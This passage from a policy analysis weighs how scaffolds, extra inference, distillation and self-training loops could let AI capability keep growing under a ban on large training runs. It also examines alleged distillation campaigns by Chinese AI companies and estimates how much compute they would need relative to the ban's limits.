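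Specialised scaffolds could therefore make an old model much better at many jobs, but someone would have to build one for each job. The cheapest way to do that may be to use the best model available when the ban began.

### What extra inference buys

More computation per answer can go into longer reasoning or into more attempts. The arithmetic is simplest for attempts. Suppose a model solves a problem with probability p each time it tries, the attempts are independent, and a reliable checker can recognise a correct answer. The chance that all n attempts fail is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one succeeds is:

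1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a model has a 50% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt, at least one of two attempts will succeed 75% of the time. If the chance is 1%, at least one of a hundred attempts will succeed 63% of the time, so a model that almost always fails on a single attempt can usually succeed when given many. If the chance is 0, it stays 0 for any number of attempts.

Scaffolds can greatly improve a fixed model's results on some work. Suppose a job has 20 steps and the model gets each one right 90% of the time. It completes the whole job only 12% of the time. If a scaffold checks every step and allows one retry, each step succeeds 99% of the time and the whole job succeeds 82% of the time. The model is no better at any single attempt, and the scaffold repeats only the steps that failed.

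But both assumptions can fail. A model that solves half the problems on a test might have an even chance on each one, or it might always solve one half and never the other. In the second case, retries add nothing. Checkers also make mistakes. Suppose p is 0.01 and the checker accepts every correct answer but also 1% of wrong ones. About half of the answers it accepts are then wrong, because wrong answers are 99 times as common. A hundred attempts now give a correct result only 44% of the time, and more attempts cannot raise this above about 50%.

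*ReCreate* (2026) reports that one model solved 147 software problems with the best single scaffold and 184 when a success with any of five scaffolds counted. The paper treats the other 37 as problems the model could solve with a better scaffold. Some of them probably are. But five scaffolds also give the model five attempts, which helps explain the gap. Liu and Han found that the tasks a given scaffold alone solved were not the same from one run to the next.

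Extra inference helps a lot where good checkers exist. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, found that success on its cybersecurity tasks rose steadily with the computation allowed for each task, and that models solved about 8% of the tasks only with a high budget. The Decoder's *UK AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* reports that extra computation helped most where agents could verify their own work by running code or testing an attack. On HealthBench, a set of medical tasks, every model stopped improving within the standard budget.

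Researchers have also estimated how much inference can stand in for training. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, uses earlier studies in which ten times as much inference often improved performance as much as a threefold to tenfold increase in pre-training. He suggests a rule of thumb, in which an order of magnitude is a factor of ten:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

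MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* gives almost the same rate. Replacing one order of magnitude of training compute takes about 1.4 orders of magnitude more inference, so each extra order of magnitude of inference replaces about 0.71 orders of magnitude of training compute.

Ord argues that this threatens the whole method of regulating AI by training compute. He imagines a model that took 10²⁴ FLOP to train and receives 10,000 times the usual inference. Under his rule this adds 2.8 orders of magnitude, so the model would perform like one that took about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which he rounds to 10²⁷. The ceiling in the MIRI agreement is also 10²⁴ FLOP, so a lawful model could perform like one several hundred times over the limit. There is no obvious way to fix the threshold, because it is meant to separate dangerous models from safe ones, and inference makes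 the danger depend on how someone uses the model.

But the person asking the question pays for all that inference. The next table applies MIRI's rate to a task that normally occupies one copy of a model for one minute. It uses the earlier rough estimates that the cluster that trained GPT-4 could run about 1,250 copies and a 16-chip cluster could run two. It also assumes the copies can divide the work perfectly, so the times are too short for most tasks.

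| Shortfall in training compute | Extra inference to make up for it | Time with 1,250 copies | Time with 2 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 25 times | About 1 second | 13 minutes |
| 100 times | 630 times | 30 seconds | 5 hours |
| 1,000 times | 16,000 times | 13 minutes | 5.5 days |

Someone with a cluster too small for inspectors to monitor could use extra inference to make up a large shortfall in capability on a few valuable questions, such as a search for one security flaw, but couldn't replace an office full of staff. Owners of large clusters could, but their system would do far less work on the same chips than a model that had reached the same level through training. Ord argues more generally that if developers reach human-level performance through inference, they can run fewer copies at once, and the first such systems may cost more than human workers. That would give governments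 some time between the arrival of general AI and its widespread use.

### Where the gains level off

Ord's rule can't hold indefinitely because, as he acknowledges, many methods of using inference reach a plateau where more computation does nothing, and getting past it takes substantial research. If a GPT-4-level model were given 100,000 times the inference, most of it might be wasted. Ord thought developers were raising these limits quickly, and noted that OpenAI's o3 made use of 10,000 times as much computation as the company's smallest reasoning model.

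MIRI found diminishing returns to extra inference, and a plateau, in every period it examined. Models with more training compute reached higher scores at any inference budget, so the best performance still required both more training compute and more inference. MIRI concludes that extra inference doesn't make training thresholds completely ineffective. However, the most inference that models could use productively grew over time.

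AISI also tested models on a longer task, a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. It gave them budgets of 10 million to 100 million tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. Performance did not plateau in that range, and the tenfold increase improved it by up to 59%. The gains were logarithmic, meaning that each further multiplication of the budget added roughly the same amount. Each equal improvement therefore required several times as many tokens as the last.

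The same experiment offers a rough test of whether an old model could catch up. With 10 million tokens, GPT-4o, from 2024, completed 1.7 steps on average, while Opus 4.6, from February 2026, completed 9.8. If GPT-4o had received the largest improvement that AISI measured for any model, ten times the budget would have taken it to 2.7 steps. At one more step for each tenfold increase, it would need about a hundred million times the computation to reach 9.8. Someone might have built GPT-4o a much better scaffold, and some of the difference comes from post-training, which a ban might still allow in small amounts, but more computation alone would not have closed the gap.

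The effect of a ban therefore depends heavily on what moves a plateau. Goemans and colleagues report that extra inference did little for earlier models, and that reinforcement learning made models better at using it. If a plateau depends mainly on what a model learned in training, a strict cap on post-training would hold it roughly where it was when the ban began. If it depends on the method of search and checking, better software alone could keep raising it. The history of reasoning systems suggests that training matters a great deal, but developers haven't had to rely on software alone, so nobody has really tested the second possibility.

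Evidence about attainable performance also points towards limits. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, collected results for about 7,000 versions of models from 2022 to 2026. For each of six tests, they estimated the score that only the top 2% of models exceed at a given amount of pre-training compute. The best simple description was an S-shaped curve that flattens out at high compute:

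attainable score = y₀ + L × σ(a + βz)

Here z is the logarithm of pre-training compute, and σ is a function that rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The minimum score is y₀, L is the maximum gain above it, and a and β determine where the score rises and how steeply. At 10²⁴ FLOP, the attainable scores were about 83% on following instructions, 56% on a hard test of knowledge and 54% on difficult maths problems.

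Whether the curve moves matters more for a ban than its shape. On four of the six tests it hardly moved, and a curve that the researchers fitted to one period's models also described the next period's well. On those tests, better post-training didn't raise the best score that a given amount of pre-training could support. On difficult maths, the curve kept rising. The researchers saw the same split among models with 13 billion parameters, whose attainable score rose over the whole period from 3% to 94% on the maths problems, but only from 15% to 52% on the knowledge test.

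The later 13-billion-parameter models may have used more training compute than the earlier ones, so the comparison doesn't cleanly measure what a ban would permit. The researchers also tested the models with a standard procedure and did not look for the best scaffold, so the curves leave out much of what a developer could add. A scaffold can often make up for missing knowledge by letting the model search, as Toolformer did. The curves are good evidence that post-training alone levels off on many tasks, but much weaker evidence about post-training combined with search tools and heavy inference.

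A popular argument in 2026 was that a moratorium on data centres would freeze only part of a "capability stack". The bottom layers are pre-training, post-training and inference, which all need chips. Above them are scaffolds, then the instructions and documents that people give a model, and then the surrounding world, where companies rebuild their software and records so that AI can use them. These upper layers are largely text files and short programs. A moratorium would slow them only a little, because people can improve them without a large cluster and satellites can't detect them.

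The people who make this argument also have substantial doubts about it. The easiest gains probably come early, so the total improvement might be two or three times rather than ten. Testing new scaffolds uses a lot of inference, which a moratorium would make scarcer. Large teams of agents may also work badly until the models themselves improve. The 35 scaffold releases without a significant gain support the idea that easy gains run out. Changes in companies and their software are harder to judge, because a test with a fixed set of tasks can't detect an economy slowly reorganizing around the models it already has.

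### Whether today's models are under-used

Some researchers believe that nobody knows how capable today's models are. Companies replace a leading model after a few months, before people have learned to get the most out of it, because working on the next one pays better. The last language models that researchers explored thoroughly were perhaps the BERT family, which Google introduced in 2018 and thousands of people spent years adapting. On this view, a strong team with several years and modest computation might get today's models to do most of the work of AI research. Most experts would doubt that, but no experiment so far could rule it out.

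Other researchers think that models have little untapped ability. Reinforcement learning already trains models heavily on the tasks that developers care about, and the remaining failures often seem to come from poor understanding. By one estimate, heavy use of inference could give a model the abilities its successors would have six to twelve months later, at a much higher cost. METR's comparison fits this view, since Anthropic and OpenAI had put far more work into their coding products than METR had into its simple scaffolds, yet the products did no better on METR's tasks.

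The sceptics' evidence comes from a period when waiting for the next model nearly always worked better than improving the current one. A ban would remove that option and leave the people who now train models with little to do but improve the ones they have. The believers' argument works only if existing models have general ability that has been neglected. A large research community can spend years on a model without finding such ability, as happened with BERT. That work made BERT useful for sorting documents and answering questions about a passage, but didn't turn it into anything like a modern assistant. The example isn't decisive, because BERT wasn't designed to write text.

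The dispute also concerns different kinds of work. Developers have trained models intensively on coding and maths, so scaffolds probably have less unused ability to bring out there. Models have had less training on long projects in ordinary businesses, so scaffolds may add more. But reliable checking makes extra attempts useful, and checking is harder in that work. Models may therefore have the most unused ability in the areas where it is hardest to bring out.

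### Whether better models gain more

If scaffolds mostly make up for a model's weaknesses, they should help less as models improve. Qian and colleagues found some support for this, since their scaffolds helped GPT-5.4-mini more than the stronger Gemini 3.5 Flash. On the easier GAIA questions, Starace also measured the largest difference, 23 points, for Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest model in the study.

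On the harder questions, Starace had predicted smaller differences between scaffolds for leading models but found otherwise. Excluding spoiled runs, Opus 4.7 benefited more from the more elaborate scaffolds than any other Anthropic model. But OpenAI's GPT-5.5 varied by only 6 points, so there was no simple relationship between ability and gains. Liu and Han saw little variation with Claude Opus 5.5, the strongest model they tested, which solved 36 to 38 of the 45 hardest tasks depending on the scaffold.

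Goemans and colleagues offer a way to reconcile these results. Basic help, such as a simple tool or a prompting trick, helps a model less if it is already competent, while complex systems with many tools and long chains of action work only if the model is good enough to use them. For example, a weak agent that can call on ten copies of itself mostly produces confusion. This explanation fits the experience of people who have tried to run large teams of agents, but few experiments have tested it directly.

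The evidence on inference is clearer. AISI tested older and newer models on cybersecurity tasks with increasing inference budgets, and the newer models kept improving at budgets where the older ones gained less. MIRI's analysis found that larger models got more from each token on harder and longer tasks, while smaller models benefited more on easy ones.

This makes the starting date of a ban more important, because a later ban would freeze stronger models, which also gain more from extra computation on difficult work. A government that waits a year can't assume that the models it freezes will have less room left to improve.

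## Measuring what distillation transfers

Distillation trains a student model on a teacher model's output so that the student learns some of the teacher's abilities, whereas scaffolds and extra inference get more out of a model without changing its weights. A training ban would leave today's best models available as teachers, and many distillation runs would fall below its thresholds. How much this weakens a ban depends on how much of a teacher's ability a student can pick up, and how much computation that takes.

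### How a student learns from a teacher

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability and then picks one. In the original form of distillation, which Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues described in 2015, the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities. Huang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Teacher-Student Capability Gaps with Recurrent Computation*, use the standard loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce:

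loss = Σ T(v) × ln(T(v) / S(v))

T(v) is the teacher's probability for token v, S(v) is the student's, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The loss is the average of the result over many positions in a text. It is zero if the two models always assign the same probabilities.

Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is". The teacher gives Canberra 80%, Sydney 15% and Melbourne 5%, while the student gives them 50%, 40% and 10%. The loss is 0.8 × ln 1.6 + 0.15 × ln 0.375 + 0.05 × ln 0.5, or about 0.19. Ordinary text would contain only the word "Canberra", so training on it would teach the student to raise that word's probability. Training on the teacher's probabilities also teaches it that Sydney is a more likely mistake than Melbourne. Huang and colleagues give equal weight to the teacher's probabilities and the real next word.

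Companies that sell access to a model usually return its text but withhold most of the probabilities. A customer can collect the answers and train a student to predict them, just as a developer does with web pages in pre-training. *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, a February 2026 issue of the newsletter Interconnects by Nathan Lambert, who helped build the open model Olmo 3, explains that this is what most people now mean by distillation. If the teacher draws its tokens at random from its probabilities, the average loss on its text equals the loss above plus a constant that the student can't change. Both methods therefore push the student in the same direction, but text takes more examples because each token is a single draw.

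In both cases the student practises on text that it did not write. When it later works alone, it may make a mistake that never came up in training and have no practice at continuing from there. On-policy distillation addresses this by having the student write the answer. The teacher then computes the probability it would have given to each token, and training moves the student towards the teacher's figures. The loss swaps the two models:

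loss = Σ S(v) × ln(S(v) / T(v))

In the Australian example this comes to about 0.23. The largest term is for Sydney, to which the student assigns a much higher probability than the teacher does. The method requires the teacher's probabilities for text that another model wrote, so in practice a developer needs the teacher's weights, which are public for open-weight models.

A teacher that scores the student's attempts runs as part of the training run, unlike one that wrote its examples in advance, so the computation used for scoring would probably count towards the MIRI agreement's limit.

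### What controlled tests found

*The Distillation Game* (Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) measured what a small model learns from the text of much stronger ones. Llama-3.2-3B, an open model with about 3 billion parameters, at first solved 0.76% of GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. After training on questions and final answers alone, it solved 3.43%. Training on reasoning traces, the steps a model writes out on the way to an answer, raised the score to 51.75% with traces from Gemini 3 Flash Preview, 53.57% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 54.78% with GPT-5.4 mini.

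The same method helped far less on MATH, a set of harder competition problems. The score rose from 1% to 11% with questions and answers alone, and to between 12% and 16% with traces. Part of the GSM8K gain probably came from the model learning to set out and finish a solution, since a model of this size with ordinary instruction training does much better than 1% on school maths. The traces may have brought out skill the model already had, which would explain why they added so little on problems beyond its ability.

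Allouah and colleagues trained on about 5,200 GSM8K problems, went through them three times and capped each example at 2,048 tokens. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, two to run the network forwards and four to work out the adjustments. That comes to less than 10¹⁸ FLOP, about a ten-thousandth of the level at which the MIRI agreement requires approval.

*Solving Without Stopping* (2026) separated two possible effects of on-policy distillation that an ordinary score combines, solving more problems and solving the same problems more often. The researchers used Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, to teach students with 4 billion, 1.7 billion and 0.6 billion parameters on 13,597 maths problems. Before and after distillation, they gave each student 32 or 48 attempts at every problem in three maths tests, and recorded how often a single attempt succeeded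 and how many problems the student solved at least once. The table gives averages over the three tests for students that reasoned at length before answering.

| Model | One attempt, before | One attempt, after | At least one success, before | At least one success, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 53% | 65% | 77% | 86% |
| 1.7 billion | 36% | 39% | 66% | 63% |
| 0.6 billion | 24% | 29% | 59% | 52% |
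| Teacher, 8 billion | 86% | | 96% | |

Distillation made single attempts more reliable but barely changed which problems the students could solve. The experiments covered three training methods, three student sizes and three tests. In all 27 combinations, the distilled student's success rate on one attempt stayed below the share of problems that the undistilled student could solve at least once in many attempts. At most an eighth of the gain came from problems that a student had never solved before training. The clearest exception was the largest student on the hardest test, the 2026 AIME, a US math competition. The share of problems it could solve at least once rose from 40% to 70%.

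The gains from distillation and from extra attempts therefore overlap. A user with a reliable checker could have got many of the same answers by running the undistilled student several times. Distillation produces those answers with less computation, but an estimate of what a ban would permit that multiplied the two gains would count much of the improvement twice.

After distillation, the smaller students also stopped ending their responses. They often reached the right value early, then kept writing until they hit the length limit. In these responses, the teacher almost never gave a noticeable probability to stopping, so the training contained almost no signal about where to stop. Before distillation, 52% of the responses that the largest student ended itself were correct, compared with 4% for the smallest. Distillation kept the correct ones and removed most of the others, so the smallest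 student ended almost none of its responses.

These students trained for only 142 steps in this mode, on maths alone, and their teacher was far from the frontier. The improvement on AIME suggests that a larger student with a stronger teacher might gain new abilities as well as reliability, but no student in the test was large enough to settle that.

### How the student's size limits it

Huang and colleagues found that a better teacher does not always produce a better student. They trained a student with 0.4 billion parameters from scratch, using teachers of 0.8 billion to 3.9 billion, and measured how well it predicted new text in bits per byte, where lower is better. The student scored 0.896 without a teacher and 0.871 at best, with teachers of 1.3 billion and 2 billion parameters. The largest teacher scored 0.702 and its student 0.873, so distillation closed about an eighth of the gap between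 that teacher and the student trained alone.

Part of this limit comes from the student's design. Huang and colleagues changed the student to use its final state for each token when processing the next one, which increased its parameter count by about 3%. It then no longer did worse with larger teachers, and it reached 0.851 with the largest. The improvement is modest, but it came from a change in method with the training data held fixed. If that kind of research continues under a ban, small students will be able to absorb more.

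A student's size also affects which examples it learns best from. Dang, Just and Jia (2026), in *Capacity-Dependent Effects of Data Selection for Reasoning*, collected several answers to each maths question from two large teachers. They trained some students on the answers closest to what they would have written themselves and others on the answers least like their own. Students with 1.5 billion and 3 billion parameters nearly always did better with the familiar answers. After five passes through the data, a student with 8 billion parameters did better with the unfamiliar ones on nine of ten tests. The small students trained on unfamiliar answers tended to repeat the question or get stuck on one line.

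The students differed in model family as well as size, which weakens the comparison. The 8-billion-parameter student was already by far the strongest before distillation, so the effect that Dang and colleagues attribute to capacity may come partly from earlier training. Both would matter under a ban, because the best available students would be the large open models that developers had already trained.

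At larger scale, Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares versions of Qwen2.5 that DeepSeek trained on the output of its reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, so Epoch AI counts only those, called active parameters.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
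| Student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student kept most of the teacher's score on MATH but lost most of it on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Its GPQA score was not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four choices. Small networks seem to hold methods for solving familiar kinds of problems much better than they hold broad knowledge. Epoch AI notes the same weakness in OpenAI's "mini" models, which often do worse on tests of recall. The pattern also matches the progress of 13-billion-parameter models between 2022 and 2026, which improved enormously on maths and much less on knowledge.

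Epoch AI estimates that distillation can reduce the computation needed for broad capability several-fold, though probably not tenfold. One piece of evidence is Olmo 3, which beat the best open models of its size on several tests with a sixth of the training tokens. Its developers also used other methods, so distillation contributed at most a sixfold saving. Savings on individual tests can be far larger, reaching several orders of magnitude on MATH. Epoch AI concludes that a company with a tenth of its rivals' computation can use distillation to narrow the gap but probably can't close it.

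### The campaigns of 2024 to 2026

Outside the laboratory, the main evidence comes from Chinese companies that trained on the output of American models. The most official account is a September advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). It alleges that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI extracted billions of tokens from American models in millions of exchanges, beginning in late 2024 or earlier. The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' development strategy and say it greatly shortens development and cuts its cost, but they don't estimate either effect.

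SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October 2026 report from an American policy institute, compiles Anthropic's published counts of exchanges with Claude. Anthropic attributes at least 44.8 million exchanges to four companies: more than 28.8 million to Alibaba, 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. SCSP labels these figures as Anthropic's allegations, and nobody outside the company has verified them.

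DeepSeek's count is hard to reconcile with the agencies' description. If each exchange averaged 2,000 tokens, 150,000 exchanges would total 300 million tokens, which is very little for a company that pre-trains on trillions. DeepSeek may have taken much more from other companies' models, but there are no comparable public counts for those. Lambert thought the Claude data was too small to affect DeepSeek's next model much and guessed that a small team had collected it.

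The dates in the advisory also conflict with the models' release dates. The agencies say that DeepSeek used twelve American models to train V3 and R1 between late 2024 and mid-2025. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. Most of the twelve, including Claude 3.7, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4, came out later, so they can't have contributed to the original versions. DeepSeek updated both models during 2025, and the agencies may have meant the updates. But GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September, after the period the agencies give. The advisory is good evidence that the agencies believe distillation was widespread, but poor evidence about which teacher models influenced which student models.

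In the advisory, the agencies call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of producing the distilled data. A limit on training compute similarly leaves out the computation used to produce that data. If teacher models wrote some of V3's training data, Scher and colleagues' figure of 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for V3 doesn't include the computation that went into the teachers.

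The sharpest dispute concerns Kimi K3, which Moonshot released on 16 July 2026. The company said it performed "competitively" with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, then the most advanced widely available model, according to Fortune (2026). Six days later the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of distilling American technology on a large scale, and the September advisory repeated that K3 had used a significant amount of Fable 5 data. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes a Moonshot employee's reply that, because Fable 5 had become public on 1 July, the accusation would mean the company had trained a new frontier model "in JUST 15 DAYS".

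The reply works against the idea that Fable 5 produced K3's basic abilities, because nobody pre-trains a model of that size in two weeks. It doesn't rule out a late round of fine-tuning. A few days of collecting data would have been enough to add something, since a large cluster could then do the training in minutes. Anthropic disclosed the 3.4 million exchanges it attributes to Moonshot in February, months before Fable 5 became public, so they can't settle the matter.

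*正听* (2026), a commentary in China's state-run Science and Technology Daily (科技日报), credits K3 to new designs for the network's attention mechanism. It reports that they helped make scaling about 2.5 times as efficient as in Moonshot's previous model, K2. The commentary also argues that distillation couldn't have produced such a good model, because copying homework can't earn top marks. That argument is weak because K3 came second or third on the two broad indexes it cites, and a successfully distilled model would also rank just behind its teacher.

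### How close the student came

The size of the gap between K3 and Fable 5 depends on the test. SCSP gives scores of 163 for Fable 5 and 158 for K3 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines more than 50 tests. That 5-point gap is closer than average, since Epoch AI reports that the best open models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of 8 points since January 2026, about the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

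K3 was much further behind on difficult cybersecurity work. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the British and American government testing institutes ran K3 through AISI's simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. In a separate test on 41 software flaws, K3 never achieved the most serious kind of exploit, but the leading models achieved it on an average of 20. Moonshot's published benchmarks also generally put K3 behind Fable 5, though ahead of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*.

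A student that learned mainly from its teacher's answers might well show this pattern, doing best on benchmark-style questions and falling behind on long tasks. But a model that had received less reinforcement learning on cybersecurity would show it too. Zvi observed in *On Kimi K3* that K3's preliminary index score lay exactly on the existing trend for Chinese models. If Fable 5's data had given K3 a large boost, the score should have been above the trend line. But earlier models on the line may also have trained on the output of American models, so the trend can't show how much distillation has contributed in total.

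Comparisons over time also fail to separate distillation from other causes of progress. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, reports AISI's finding that recent open models match closed ones from four to seven months earlier on cybersecurity tests, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. This second gap narrowed while distillation was growing and Chinese companies were improving their own methods. A clean measurement would need two versions of a frontier model, identical except that one had no distilled data, and no developer has published such a comparison.

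### Whether distillation does the main work

Lambert argues in *How distillation is used today* that distilled data mostly gives a model its start. A developer collects about a million prompts, gets good answers from a strong model and fine-tunes on them. The developer then spends a long time generating and filtering more data and applying large-scale reinforcement learning. Lambert thinks distillation contributed more when fine-tuning supplied a larger share of the final performance, and he expects distillation's share to keep falling. He thinks Fable 5 probably had no effect on K3 as a teacher.

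This is because in reinforcement learning the student must produce its own attempts, which takes most of the computation. A teacher can't produce them for the student, but it can grade them. Anthropic reported that DeepSeek had used Claude as a grader, but Lambert considers the reported numbers very small and notes that grading everything with a frontier model would cost too much. He also finds that the best teacher is often a smaller and unexpected model, which fits Huang and colleagues' result that a stronger teacher can produce a worse student.

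Beren Millidge, a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, reaches a similar conclusion. He describes distilled data as a cheap way to get reasoning started and says the large gains come from reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. His best evidence is an experiment in DeepSeek's original R1 paper, which trained a reasoning model from a base model with reinforcement learning alone. The result was less efficient and somewhat odd, but it worked. He adds that American companies also train models on demonstrations they buy from human experts, and that Chinese companies could do the same if they lost access to American models.

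Both men train models on other models' output, so they have an interest in the answer, as Anthropic does on the other side. Their account is still more specific than the agencies', and it explains why companies with plenty of distilled data also build large systems for reinforcement learning. But distillation remains important, because a model that never solves a problem gives reinforcement learning no success to reinforce. A few thousand good demonstrations can raise the success rate from zero to a few per cent, and reinforcement learning can then raise it further. Lambert's example is a physics benchmark called CritPt, where American companies are far ahead and a first set of answers from a frontier model would be very useful. Millidge replies that this first success is rarely the main obstacle, and that varied tasks and reliable checkers are harder to get.

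The laboratory evidence isn't enough to decide between them. Allouah and colleagues raised a student from almost no correct answers to about half with a few thousand traces, which supports the idea that demonstrations can start a new ability. *Solving Without Stopping* found little growth in the range of problems a student could solve at all, but it used on-policy distillation, which starts from the student's own attempts. Nobody has yet compared the two methods on a large student that fails completely in a field its teacher has mastered.

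### What 45 million exchanges amount to

A rough calculation shows where campaigns of this size would fall under a training ban. Suppose each of 45 million exchanges contains 2,000 tokens, for a total of 9 × 10¹⁰. Suppose also that the student's pre-training corpus has 15 trillion tokens. The exchanges then equal 0.6% of the corpus. For the student, assume 10¹¹ active parameters, which is close to the 104 billion that a reader's comment on *On Kimi K3* gives for that model. At six operations per parameter per token, one pass through the data takes:

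6 × 10¹¹ × 9 × 10¹⁰ = 5.4 × 10²² FLOP

This is about half the MIRI agreement's cap of 10²³ FLOP on further training of an old model, but well above the 10²² at which inspectors must approve a run. The result depends heavily on the length of an exchange. Lambert assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, which is plausible for transcripts of long coding tasks. The agencies' phrase "billions of tokens" in "millions of exchanges" suggests something nearer a thousand, if they meant it precisely. The table shows the same calculation for these lengths and for two smaller data sets, the roughly 4 billion tokens that Epoch AI says are enough to distil DeepSeek-R1 and the 20 billion used to fine-tune Olmo 3.

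| Training data | Tokens | Share of the corpus | Training compute (FLOP) | Under the MIRI agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enough to distil DeepSeek-R1 | 4 × 10⁹ | 0.03% | 2.4 × 10²¹ | No approval needed |
| Olmo 3's fine-tuning set | 2 × 10¹⁰ | 0.13% | 1.2 × 10²² | Needs approval |
| 45 million exchanges of 2,000 tokens | 9 × 10¹⁰ | 0.6% | 5.4 × 10²² | Needs approval |
| 45 million exchanges of 10,000 tokens | 4.5 × 10¹¹ | 3% | 2.7 × 10²³ | Over the cap |
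| 45 million exchanges of 25,000 tokens | 1.1 × 10¹² | 7.5% | 6.8 × 10²³ | Over the cap |

The cap would therefore stop a student from using the longest transcripts in full, but it would allow data sets large enough to be useful. Lambert thinks that 150 to 400 billion tokens, his estimate for Moonshot and MiniMax together, could meaningfully improve a model's post-training. The cap would allow a student of this size about 170 billion tokens.

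On-policy distillation uses up the allowance faster. The student writes its own answers, which takes about two operations per parameter for each token, and a teacher of the same size takes another two to score them. The total for 9 × 10¹⁰ tokens rises to 9 × 10²² FLOP, which is just under the cap, and a teacher twice as large would push it over. Reinforcement learning uses still more, because the student writes many attempts at each problem. If Lambert and Millidge are right that this practice produces most of the gain, a cap on post-training limits the most productive part of the process, provided that the practice counts toward the cap.

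### When no stronger teacher arrives

So far, every year has brought better teachers. SCSP reports that MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within a day of its release. A training ban would end the supply of stronger teachers from large runs. Students would then approach the best models that existed when the ban began, and how close they came would depend on the kind of student.

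A new network could train with up to 10²⁴ FLOP under the MIRI agreement. If distillation reduces the computation needed by a factor of six, which is Epoch AI's upper bound from Olmo 3, that network could match an ordinary model trained with 6 × 10²⁴, about what OpenAI used for gpt-oss-120B. Leading developers had passed 10²⁵ by 2025, so without further progress in methods the student would remain well short of the best teachers on broad tests. An existing open model is a more promising student. Kimi K3 is already pre-trained and has 2.8 trillion parameters, most of them unused on any one token. It can store more knowledge than a small network, and the post-training cap would let its owners train it on a good deal of distilled data. The gap between open and closed models would probably shrink for a time and then roughly settle at a level set by the last closed models.

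Distillation also reduces the hardware needed to run a model at that level. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters in total. At one byte per parameter, it needs the memory of at least nine H100 chips, while its 32-billion-parameter student fits on one. A 16-chip cluster, which the MIRI agreement would leave unmonitored, could therefore hold one copy of the teacher or sixteen of the student. The student scores 62% on GPQA against the teacher's 72%, but for routine work the extra copies are often worth the loss in ability, and the work moves to hardware that inspectors would not visit.

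Public models might also keep improving after a ban without anyone breaking it. Lambert notes that leading companies use unreleased models to write training data for the models they sell. A company that held such a model when the ban began could go on distilling it into smaller products for a year or more. Customers would see steady progress, though the companies would only be releasing ability that already existed. An authority that judged the ban by public test scores could easily conclude that it was failing.

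A student can also surpass its teacher. Lambert recalls a period when Claude Sonnet, Anthropic's mid-sized model, was ahead of the larger Opus, and he attributes much of that to good distillation from Opus. A student can learn from several teachers, taking coding from one and mathematics from another, and could in principle match the best of them in each field. The agencies say that Chinese companies try to do this. These gains would end once the student had caught up with every teacher, unless the teachers improved. A frozen teacher can still produce better answers than usual if it makes many attempts and only those that pass a check are kept. A student trained on those answers may learn to produce them on the first attempt, even if the student is a copy of the teacher.

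## Checking whether a model can train on its own improved output

A model trained on its own checked answers can go back into the scaffold and produce better answers to train on, so it could keep improving after every student had caught up with the last strong teacher. Each round begins with amplification, in which a scaffold or extra inference gets better answers from the model than it gives unaided, and ends with distillation of those answers back into the model:

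M(k+1) = distil(amplify(M(k)))

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) tested an early version of training a model on its own improved output, in which the training answers to hard problems came from combining answers to easier ones. The paper demonstrated this only on algorithmic tasks. Ord thinks a language model might improve its general intelligence this way, but that the process could plateau quickly, need a much bigger model at each round, or take years of engineering.

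### When the loop stops

Suppose a model solves a problem on 10% of its attempts. If it makes 20 attempts and a reliable checker picks out a correct one, it succeeds 88% of the time. Training on the correct attempts raises the 10% success rate, and after enough rounds a single attempt nearly always succeeds. More attempts then add almost nothing, so further training on that problem has little effect.

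A model that trains on its own output keeps improving only if that training also helps it with harder problems. If its chance of solving a harder problem rises from 0.1% to 1% per attempt, the chance that at least one of 20 attempts succeeds rises from 2% to 18%. The model can then train on correct answers that it rarely produced before.

The loop stops when amplification adds nothing, either because the model already solves every problem it is given or because it never solves the ones that remain. It also stops when the model is too small to learn to do what the scaffold does. If the checker accepts wrong answers, the model trains on its own mistakes.

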